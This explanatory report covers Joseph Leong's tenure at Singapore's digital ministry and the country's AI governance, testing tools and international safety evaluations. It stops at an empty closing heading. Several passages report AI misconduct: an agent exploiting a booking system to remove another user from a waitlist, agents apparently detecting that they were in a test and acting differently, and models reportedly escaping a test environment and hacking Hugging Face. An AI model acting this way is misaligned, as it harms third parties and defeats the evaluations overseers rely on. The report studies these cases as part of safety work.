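# Joseph Leong on Singapore's AI governance and international AI safety cooperation

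## Who is Joseph Leong, and what has he said publicly about AI?

Joseph Leong Weng Keong is a Singaporean civil servant and former naval officer. From 1 April 2022 to 1 April 2026 he was permanent secretary of Singapore's digital ministry, the senior civil servant who runs the ministry under an elected minister. He then moved to the equivalent post in defence. The digital ministry was called the Ministry of Communications and Information until July 2024, when it became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI).

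Leong's office matters to AI policy because of what the ministry and its agencies did during his four years there. ChatGPT came out eight months after he arrived. By the time he left, Singapore had a second national AI strategy, a foundation for open-source AI testing tools and an AI safety institute. It had also hosted the conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda for AI safety. Almost all the material on AI under Leong's own name that is easy to find is in one signed article and some passages in annual reports, and none of it is a speech.

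### From the navy to the digital ministry

Leong joined the Singapore Armed Forces in 1990, served 24 years in the navy and rose to Rear-Admiral. He spent much of that career in intelligence and information systems. His posts included Director of Military Intelligence and Chief of Command, Control, Communications, Computers and Intelligence, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Board Chairman Appointed to GovTech* (2022). From 2014 to 2019 he was Director of the Security and Intelligence Division, Singapore's foreign intelligence service.

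In 2019 Leong became Permanent Secretary (Defence Development). He also became Second Permanent Secretary in the communications ministry, now the digital ministry, and for cybersecurity in the Prime Minister's Office. So he already knew the digital ministry when he took charge of it three years later.

Leong took on several jobs at once in April 2022, which the Public Service Division, the civil service's personnel office, listed in *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022). He took over the ministry and the cybersecurity post from Yong Ying-I, who was retiring. He also took over the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group from Ng Chee Khern. The group is responsible for Singapore's programme to bring digital technology into public services and daily life. On the same day, he succeeded Ng as chairman of the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds much of the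 government's own software. He was also chairing the country's defence research laboratories at the time.

The official reason for combining the posts was "greater synergies" between digital government, the digital economy and cybersecurity. The change also put one official at the head of the bodies that promote AI, those that use it and those that write guidance on it. He therefore writes about AI risk as someone who also has software to roll out.

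Leong left his three digital posts on 1 April 2026. The Public Service Division's *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026) announced his appointment as Permanent Secretary (Defence), replacing Chan Heng Kee, who became Head of Civil Service. Chng Kai Fong, who had worked alongside Leong since 2022, took over all three digital posts. Foo Chi Hsia, a career diplomat, joined as Second Permanent Secretary (Digital Development) and took a parallel post in the foreign ministry.

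### What a permanent secretary does

A Singaporean minister is a Member of Parliament who sits in the Cabinet, sets the ministry's policy and answers for it in public. Josephine Teo was the minister throughout Leong's time as permanent secretary. The permanent secretary advises the minister, manages the staff and budget, and makes sure the policy is carried out. The post is called "permanent" because its holder is a civil servant and does not leave office with the minister.

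The job appears to be broad. In its tribute to Yong, the Public Service Division credits the ministry under her leadership with work on digital infrastructure, regulation and "digital diplomacy", and credits Yong herself with reorganising the ministry.

In October 2022, during Singapore International Cyber Week, Leong received Wang Lei, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs. According to *MFA Coordinator for Cyber Affairs Wang Lei Paid Courtesy Call* (2022), a short summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two agreed that their countries should cooperate more on cyber and digital matters, given a difficult geopolitical climate and a weak world economy. The summary gives only the Chinese side's account and doesn't mention AI, but it shows that Leong dealt directly with foreign officials on related subjects.

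The ministry oversees several agencies with their own chief executives. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecommunications and media and does much of Singapore's work on AI governance and testing. The Cyber Security Agency protects networks, the Personal Data Protection Commission enforces the privacy law, and GovTech serves the rest of the government. The ministry also oversees the National Library Board.

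This makes it hard to tell from outside what Leong personally decided. Even inside the ministry, he was not the only permanent secretary. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Senior Management* page from around mid-2024 lists Leong first, then Chng, also a permanent secretary, and then deputy secretaries, including Poon Hong Yuen for "Digital Economy & International". A testing framework from IMDA or a negotiating position abroad could have come from any of these people, or from the minister.

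The same caution applies to what he says, because Singapore's civil servants are politically neutral by convention, and a permanent secretary speaking in public normally sets out positions the government already holds. Leong may well believe everything he says, but his statements are better evidence of what the government wanted people to hear than of his private opinions.

### AI in the GovTech messages, 2022 to 2024

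As GovTech's chairman, Leong signed a short message at the front of each annual report. The readers are GovTech's staff, other public agencies, technology suppliers and interested citizens. The messages are promotional, and staff often draft such texts, so they are unlikely to contain a theory of AI risk. But because they come out every year, changes of emphasis are easy to see.

In GovTech's *Annual Report 2021/2022*, his first as chairman, Leong writes about the pandemic, moving government systems to the cloud and training officials. He does not mention AI, although the agency was already using machine learning, for instance to analyse economic data and personalise government emails.

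In GovTech's *Annual Report FY 2022/2023*, Leong gives AI its own heading and describes Pair, a chatbot based on ChatGPT that helps officials with writing, research and coding. He also mentions an AI search engine for job seekers and a screening test for early dementia. "The AI revolution is already changing the way we work," he writes in the closing paragraph, arguing that the government must move fast to build up its abilities. Because new technologies bring cyber threats, he says, it must also build secure platforms to keep the trust of citizens and businesses. His concern here is with people attacking government systems, and he does not yet raise the possibility that an AI system might itself behave in harmful ways.

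Most of the AI material in GovTech's *Annual Report 2023*, which covers the year to March 2024, is again about tools: AIBots, which agencies can use to make their own chatbots, and LaunchPad, a central site for trying out AI products, which drew more than 400 ideas from across the government. But Leong now adds that GovTech is improving its ability to "test and validate the safety and security of AI systems" and has written playbooks to help developers build trustworthy ones. He doesn't explain what the tests look for or what happens to a system that fails.

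### The 2025 article for public officers

Leong's fullest statement on AI is *AI in the Public Service*, which he wrote mainly for fellow officials. It appeared in January 2025 in an issue of ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, devoted to AI. The article page has no byline, but the issue's contents page names him as the author. Teo wrote the foreword. Lee Wan Sie and Nur Syahidah Sahrom contributed a separate piece on how Singapore governs AI, which may be why Leong writes more about using AI than controlling it.

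Leong explains that Singapore's first national AI strategy, in 2019, concentrated on specialised uses in chosen sectors. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, then made it possible for people without specialist training to apply AI to many kinds of work, and Singapore responded with National AI Strategy 2.0. Leong wants the new strategy to lead to breakthroughs in fields such as cancer research and climate change, and to everyday use of AI by a large number of people. In the public service, the goal is to "not only do things better, but do better things". He considers saving time on existing tasks a smaller benefit than what agencies could gain by rethinking how they operate, and he expects managing that change to be the hard part. He also acknowledges that a simpler computer program will sometimes do the job better than AI.

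Leong then addresses the objection that officials should perhaps avoid AI because government work involves sensitive information and AI depends on large amounts of data. He accepts that the danger is real but argues that it varies greatly by task and that most government tasks are low-risk. For these, the government has cut back the compliance burden in Instruction Manual 8, its internal IT rulebook, while keeping basic rules on data protection, cybersecurity and backup. Sensitive content is to move into a separate computing environment over one to two years, so that everyone else can use online tools on a reasonably secure network.

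Leong thinks critical services need stronger safeguards and a more conservative approach, but he does not want to exclude AI from them, writing that it "is not all or nothing". He writes that officials who handle sensitive information every day do not want to be stuck in "the Stone Age", and that engineers can configure the tools differently for them.

For cases that fall between the easy and the critical, Leong leaves the decision to the heads of the agencies concerned, because "no one else can own the risk calculations". This only works if they are competent to decide. Officials tend to avoid tools they don't understand, and Leong says an agency that cannot assess risks is already running one. He therefore emphasises training and access to experts.

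This approach makes good sense because a hospital knows more about what could go wrong in a hospital than a central technology office does, and one strict rule for all uses would block many harmless ones. Its weak point is that the agency that wants the benefits of a new system also decides whether the risk is acceptable. Leong offers the agency central frameworks, shared tools and advice, but he describes no outside body that would check its judgement or overrule it. The scheme also sorts uses by how sensitive the data are and how critical the service is. That is sensible for an office chatbot, but it would not catch a danger that comes from the model itself, such as a very capable system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and Leong does not discuss such dangers.

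Later in the article, Leong discusses governance more broadly and gives the state two tasks. The "progressive" task is to use AI on big problems in health, transport and energy. Private companies may neglect some problems because solving them doesn't pay, and then governments have to bring in the expertise, alone or together. The "defensive" task is to deal with harm. People need assurance, he writes, that powerful technology comes with good governance frameworks and testing methods, and with regulation where necessary. He presents the December 2023 Singapore Conference on AI as part of this effort. The government wanted to bring together experts from around the world who shared the aim of keeping AI a force for good.

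Leong argues briefly for international work on AI. He says companies abroad build most of the technology and deploy it from there, so "there is only so much our domestic laws can do". A substantial part of the government's work is therefore to join international efforts on AI rules and norms "as early and substantially as possible". He also says the agencies that understand a particular field are best placed to govern AI in it, and each has foreign counterparts to work with. A roundtable of government bodies meets regularly to share developments and find help. The centre supplies guidance on matters such as data security, and common tools for protecting privacy, testing systems and detecting bias or abuse.

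The argument's premise about where AI comes from is hard to dispute, but a country can still set conditions for using foreign products on its own territory, as the European Union does with its AI Act. The argument is probably stronger for Singapore than for Europe, because Singapore is a much smaller market and a foreign company would lose less by staying away. Leong does not discuss this. His claim is best read as one about the limits of national law, not a rejection of it, since he writes that the government is studying deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) with a view to legislation as well as technical tools.

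He also leaves open what the international rules should contain. He does not propose limits on training powerful models, duties for the companies that build them, or an international inspectorate. He wants regulation to protect people from AI's "worst effects" but never says what those are. The concrete problems he names are privacy, security, bias, abuse and deepfakes. People who worry about human extinction and people who dismiss that worry could both agree with nearly everything in the article.

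Leong ends by asking officials to start small, accept some failures and learn from them, because no government has a ready playbook. This is good advice for a meeting-notes tool, but less suitable where a single failure could do serious harm. Those cases would need his own more conservative approach to critical services.

### After the article

His next message, in GovTech's *Annual Report 2024/2025*, makes the same case with more figures. Leong writes that the government is "still in the early stages" of using AI for the public good. He reports that Pair saves an average of 50 minutes per task in coding, writing and data analysis, and that an automatic transcription tool has cut the time government call-centre staff spend documenting a case by 72 per cent, or about 99 seconds per call. He does not say how GovTech measured these savings. He also writes that advances in AI make work on trust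 "more critical than ever", and names two new products, Litmus and Sentinel, that guide developers in building safe and reliable AI applications. By this point he routinely reports on safety tools, but still presents them as a feature of government software.

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay on the Singapore Consensus for the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes a more detailed case for international AI safety research. Its authors write as representatives of IMDA and members of the OECD's network of AI experts. IMDA came under Leong's ministry, but nothing in the essay connects him with it.

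## How does Singapore govern and test AI at home?

Singapore has no general law on AI. During Leong's four years, the ministry and its agencies gave companies voluntary guidance and testing tools, and used binding law only for particular harms.

AI Verify, IMDA's framework and software for testing AI systems, is voluntary. Singapore also has binding rules, such as its ban on election deepfakes. MDDI introduced the bill on 9 September 2024, according to its *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024), and Parliament passed it five weeks later. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that the ban took effect on 15 April 2025, when the President issued the writ for the general election. From then until polls closed on 3 May, it was illegal to publish, boost, share or repost deepfakes of candidates.

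The split probably depends largely on how easy each rule is to write. A legislator can describe a fake video of a candidate in a sentence or two, but there is no agreed definition of a safe chatbot and no agreed test for one. In February 2026, while Leong was still in office, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would mandate content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing", and that it had tried to give practical support in the meantime.

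### National AI Strategy 2.0

The December 2023 strategy is mainly a plan for spreading AI through the economy and public services. Its vision is AI for the public good, for Singapore and the world. Like Leong, Teo (2025) argued in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI* that commercial applications would not be enough, and her examples of public uses included policing.

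The government raised its target for AI practitioners from 5,000 to 15,000. Teo hoped to add lawyers, accountants and doctors who would take up AI early and show their colleagues how to use it. She put the workforce at about 3.5 million, of which 15,000 is less than half a per cent, and said the country would need far more competent users. By August 2026 the National AI Impact Programme aimed to make 100,000 workers "AI-bilingual" (SMU Academy, 2026).

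The share of larger companies using AI rose from 44 to 62.5 per cent in 2024, according to AAP's official release *Building AI-Ready Enterprises*. In 2026 the government added "AI Missions" for key sectors. *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) describes a general move from pilot projects to everyday use in companies.

The strategy calls for more high-performance computing, but Singapore controls this part of the plan least because the chips come from abroad. In November 2026, the United States introduced new restrictions and licensing requirements on sales of advanced chips to Singapore. Teo promised that legitimate businesses would keep their access to AI infrastructure, according to CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026), but keeping that promise depends partly on US decisions.

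The government also updated the strategy in 2026. The update includes a commitment to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", which MPs soon began quoting to the ministry.

### How AI Verify works

IMDA released AI Verify in 2022. A bank could use it on a model that predicts which borrowers will repay their loans. The bank would start from 11 principles, which the AI Verify Foundation describes as internationally recognised. They include transparency, fairness, security, robustness, accountability and human oversight.

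The bank then works through the process checks, which are questions about how its staff built the model and how they run it. It supports its answers with documents. For human oversight, it might produce the internal rule that lets a loan officer overturn the model's decision.

The technical tests come next, and they cover only the principles that software can measure. To test fairness, the software compares the model's error rates for different groups, such as men and women. To test robustness, it distorts the input data slightly and checks whether the predictions get worse. To test explainability, it estimates how much each piece of information, such as income, contributed to a prediction. The bank runs the tests on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand its model or its customers' data to the government.

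At the end, the bank gets a report with the test results and its answers to the process checks. It can show the report to customers and regulators or keep it private. There is no pass mark, and no outsider checks the evidence unless the bank arranges it. So the report is most useful to a company that wants to find its own faults, and much less useful as proof to anyone else.

These technical tests suit models that predict a number or a category. A chatbot can answer the same question in many acceptable ways, so testers need other methods. The foundation's Project Moonshot, a free toolkit, lets them ask a language model large sets of test questions and attack it to see what it reveals (red-teaming). In May 2025 IMDA extended the AI Verify framework to generative AI. It also published a draft Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models, and issued the final version in January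 2026.

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the draft covered: hallucination (confident but invented answers), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to deliberate attack. In *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*, the junior minister Tan (2025) said seven baseline tests from the draft were available on Moonshot from the start. He called the kit "a set of voluntary guidelines" for businesses that don't know where to begin.

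### The AI Verify Foundation

More than 50 companies had shown interest in AI Verify by June 2023, according to *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (Teo, 2023). That month, Teo announced that Singapore would open AI Verify's code to everyone and set up a foundation to steer its development. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, began with seven premier members: IMDA itself, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investment company Temasek. The foundation's networking reception in May 2026 drew more than 200 people from the testing business, other industries and government.

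Most of the founding members sell AI or related software. They know the technology well, but they also have an interest in tests that their own products can pass. Open code helps because critics can read the tests and propose harder ones, though it doesn't settle who decides which risks to test for.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

A company that tests its own system may miss problems or avoid looking for them, so in February 2025 IMDA and the foundation began an experiment with outside testers. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Under the ground rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or about to go live. The tester had to come from a different organisation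 and examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it.

The applications summarised documents, extracted data, translated, wrote code and answered questions. Twelve of the 17 were for internal users, and a person remained involved in 12. The pilot's findings therefore apply more to AI that assists staff than to AI that acts alone.

Deciding what to test was difficult. Most participants cared about accuracy and robustness, the regulations that applied to their particular use, and content safety. They mostly built test data for their specific use and rarely used standard benchmark datasets, except to check the content of applications open to the public. They relied on human reviewers and other language models to mark the answers. The models were fast and flexible, but many participants warned that they carried their own risks and needed checking against human judgement.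 The report also advises testers to look at the intermediate steps inside an application, because the final output may not show where a fault began.

In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Changi General Hospital used it to test a chatbot that uses guidelines from SingHealth, a public healthcare group, to answer junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. Guardrails AI was the outside tester, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

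This case illustrates the pilot's advice. A general medical exam would be a poor test of the chatbot, because a model could pass it and still misquote SingHealth's own dosing rules. A tester would need questions based on those rules, including difficult cases such as a patient with poor kidney function. If the chatbot gave a wrong dose, the tester would want to know whether it had found the wrong passage or misread the right one, because the two errors need different fixes. A clinician would have to mark at least some of the answers, because an AI judge might accept the chatbot's plausible mistakes.

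Language can cause similar problems. Another Sandbox team tested a Thai company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A benchmark in standard English would not have covered most of these.

### AI agents and accredited testers

An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, for instance by using websites, files and payment systems. Teo launched guidance for companies that deploy agents on 22 January 2026, about ten weeks before Leong left. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. According to a later Baker McKenzie note (2026), an update on 20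 May, after Leong left, added advice on groups of agents working together, agents supplied by other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

IMDA followed this in October 2026 with a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports several cases that show why companies needed one, which IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited at the launch. In one, a user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place might have counted this as a success.

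Testers who follow the kit therefore examine which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what decisions it made and whether it kept to its permissions. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), the company identifies the risks, designs tests, analyses the results and activity logs, and then keeps monitoring and retesting. More than 20 companies advised on the kit, among them Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

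On the same day, Ng named the first five firms that the foundation had accredited to test other companies' AI: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Teo had announced the scheme in May. The foundation examines each firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, and charges no fee. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only particular kinds of test.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and an assessment does not cover later changes to the system. The second limit could matter a great deal. In *MOS Jasmin Lau's Speech at KPMG Singapore's Launch of Trusted AI Centre*, the junior minister Lau (2026) said that assurance is "always behind" if auditors work in cycles of months while an AI system changes in weeks or days. She wants continuous monitoring run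 with AI. That may well be necessary, but it raises the pilot's problem again of how far to trust an AI judge.

### The dispute over voluntary governance

The obvious objection is that none of this is binding, so a careless company can skip the testing. In May 2026, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agent framework from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) replied in writing. Ruling-party MPs asked similar questions. In July, Alex Yeo cited the updated strategy and asked which risk thresholds would justify regulation (MDDI, 2026). When Cai asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) began its answer by referring him to the January guidance.

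The numbers give the critics some support. By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 12 countries and territories, whereas well over half of Singapore's larger companies were already using AI in 2024. Many of those companies may test their AI privately, but the public has no way of knowing whether they do.

The government replies that rules should follow tested practice. In a September 2026 post reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026), Teo wrote that safeguards for advanced AI still need research and testing. She compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and said AI would need something similar "in time to come". Aviation rules are compulsory, so she seems to agree with her critics that AI rules should eventually be compulsory too, but to disagree about when.

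The pilot is good evidence for her side. If Parliament had required every company to pass a standard benchmark in 2024, Changi's hospital would have spent money on a test and learned little about its chatbot. The voluntary work is also starting to produce formal standards. According to Enterprise Singapore, the government's enterprise agency, Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI that builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit.

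But this is only a reason for the state to wait before prescribing a particular test. A government could require a hospital or a bank to have an outsider test its riskier systems, and to disclose the results, without specifying the method. Such a rule is more practical than it was in 2024 because the accreditation scheme now has five recognised firms to do the work, although they could not test a whole economy.

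The objection is also that tests of applications reveal little about the dangers of the most capable models. The pilot's organisers chose to focus on applications because they considered work on model safety necessary but not sufficient, and wanted to fill a gap that others had left. But application tests do leave a serious gap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The incident involved no application deployed by a hospital or bank, so an application test would have had nothing to examine. Singapore's AI Safety Institute does evaluate models, but MDDI (2026) recorded that an MP asked in May whether the government had the capacity to assess how well Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could find unknown security flaws.

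Leong's point about the limits of domestic law also applies to the Hugging Face attack, but the case for compulsory rules is stronger for agents that companies deploy in Singapore.

The government moved some way in this direction in October 2026. Teo said AI companies' own safeguards were insufficient because malicious users can switch to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). Four days later, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering tougher measures. Tan Kiat How then told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations applied to agents and that the ministry was reviewing how to strengthen them, according to Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). He added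 that regulators were working with operators of critical services on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not". In early November, Lau told Parliament that Singapore was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and foreign partners, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

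## How does Singapore work with other governments on AI safety?

Singapore's work with other governments on AI safety is mostly about how to test AI models. Its AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI, does the technical work. IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the institute on 22 May 2024, according to the university's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre had opened two years earlier to develop privacy technology and ways of judging whether an AI system deserves trust.

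IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas: methods for testing models, safe design and deployment, the risks of AI-generated content, and governance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute now focuses its testing on agents and on languages other than English, according to its *About Us* page. The institute also studies AI's effects on people, such as emotional dependency.

The centre's researchers handle the science, while IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments. IMDA is also in overall charge, so the institute is not independent of the state. The institute's published remit does not include the power to demand access to a company's model or delay a release.

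### The international network

Nine countries and the European Union set up a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and in December 2025 became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", but the members still work on testing. In 2026 they finished their first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation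 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote an accompanying piece on how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, which was also the focus of Singapore's domestic assurance pilot.

Singapore became co-lead of the network's testing track. In February 2025 Teo said the institutes were "taking joint action" as well as exchanging notes, as GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reported. The network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, one across languages in February 2025 and one of agents in July 2025.

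### Two models in ten languages

Developers do most of their safety training and testing in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Malay. The February 2025 exercise, a project of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, looked for such gaps. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Singapore and Japan as leaders of the language tests and Britain as leader of a separate cybersecurity strand. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) describes the result only as a joint testing report with Japan. Vij, Chua and colleagues published the detailed language results a year later in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

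The testers chose Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. They collected 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though for some languages they translated only part of the set. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

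Singapore ran the prompts through both models on Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the participating institutes then judged the answers in the languages they knew. When a person and the AI judge disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report doesn't reveal which model got which score. Most languages scored slightly below English, by no more than about 10 to 15 per cent. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of these prompts. Japanese and Korean have plenty of training text, so a shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 per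 cent below the best other language on one model and 14 per cent below on the other.

The AI judge was useful as a first filter but could not replace human reviewers. It disagreed with them on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin. They often disagreed about answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, in one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of another man's hair. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead.

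The exercise's published results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. Translation also caused problems, because a prompt written for one country may not apply in another. Canada's reviewers noted that one prompt about copyright in T.S. Eliot's work no longer tested anything, since the copyright had expired in Canada. The network warned in 2025 that the results did not show whether any system was unsafe or fit for release, so they are more useful for improving tests than for deciding which models to trust.

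### The test of agents

Testers applied some of those lessons in the July 2025 exercise on agents, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They used two AI judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main worksheet. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity.

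In Singapore's part, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. In one task, the agent was asked to post some tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user about it. The better agent passed about 46 per cent of its tasks and the other about 23 per cent.

These figures are less alarming than they look because they count incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. An agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools, and around 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. The AI judges also did worse than before, disagreeing with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

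More worryingly, the agents sometimes seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. In one, an agent invented a false identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. If an agent behaves differently when a task looks like a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

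Singapore had a great deal of influence over these exercises because it did so much of the work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined who did what in all three and found that the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent test, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutions best placed to notice this had little control over the tools. So the network gave Singapore real authority despite its small size, but it didn't give much to Kenya, which has fewer resources.

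Adan and colleagues also record that the United States took no part in the agent test, and they found no later joint exercise.

### Agreements with Britain, the EU, the United States and China

Teo and the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum on AI safety in London on 6 November 2024. According to MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), the memorandum covers joint research, international standards, information sharing and the development of safety tests. The two institutes do the work, and the listed terms put no duties on AI companies.

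Two weeks later, Leong himself signed a similar arrangement with Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department. MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) lists joint assessments of the capabilities, limitations and risks of general-purpose models, along with shared benchmarks and research. So Leong had signed a plan to study dangers from the models themselves, which his article for public officers left out two months later.

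The most concrete result of Singapore's work with the United States is a "crosswalk" between AI Verify and the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. The crosswalk, announced in MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, is a pair of tables that match each item in one framework with the nearest items in the other, so a company that has followed one can see how much of the other it has already covered. It does not oblige either government to accept the other's tests.

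In July 2024 the two governments planned to extend the mapping to generative AI, explore common guidelines for red-teaming and have their institutes cooperate, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). NIST (2025) published the generative AI table in May 2025, so technical cooperation continued after Trump succeeded Biden, at least in this modest form.

Singapore's cooperation with China is more limited. At the first Singapore-China Digital Policy Dialogue, held in Beijing in June 2024, a work group on AI governance agreed to promote "mutual learning" and a better understanding of each other's frameworks, according to MDDI's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024). The second dialogue, in September 2025, dealt mainly with data flows and digital technology in trade and logistics, according to MDDI's *Singapore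 and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025). That December, Teo said China wanted to learn more about Singapore's experience with the AI Verify Foundation. None of these accounts mentions a joint safety test.

### ASEAN

Singapore has more room to lead in its own region. It chairs the working group on AI governance of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and helped produce the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in 2024. The guide gives companies and governments voluntary recommendations, which no member state has to turn into law. Thian reports in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* that Teo described it that year as an agreement on the kinds of AI deployment that "should be encouraged". ASEAN has since expanded the guide to cover generative AI.

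The next step is testing. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*, Teo (2026) said that ASEAN members are looking at practical tools and hope to develop shared safety benchmarks that reflect the region's concerns. Singapore had already tried such testing on a small scale in November 2024, when IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together more than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries to probe four models in their own languages for cultural stereotypes.

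AI Verify is voluntary in Singapore, so Singapore can hardly ask its neighbours to make it compulsory. Its methods may spread further through the proposed international standard for testing generative AI, which other governments could adopt without using a Singaporean product. Standards bodies were due to discuss the proposal in Singapore in April 2026, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Leong had left the ministry a few weeks earlier.

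Teo wants ASEAN to begin with harms that ministers already face, especially abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026), she argued that if the discussion feels too theoretical, her colleagues may lose interest before they have built any foundations for cooperation. Starting with these harms is a sensible way to get ten or more governments to work together, but it also means that loss of control over very capable systems will probably come late on the regional agenda, if at all.

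Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. It plans to focus on moving data across borders, helping smaller firms and aligning members' approaches to AI governance, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026). The chair can set the agenda but cannot impose rules on other members.

### Can a small state bring rival powers together?

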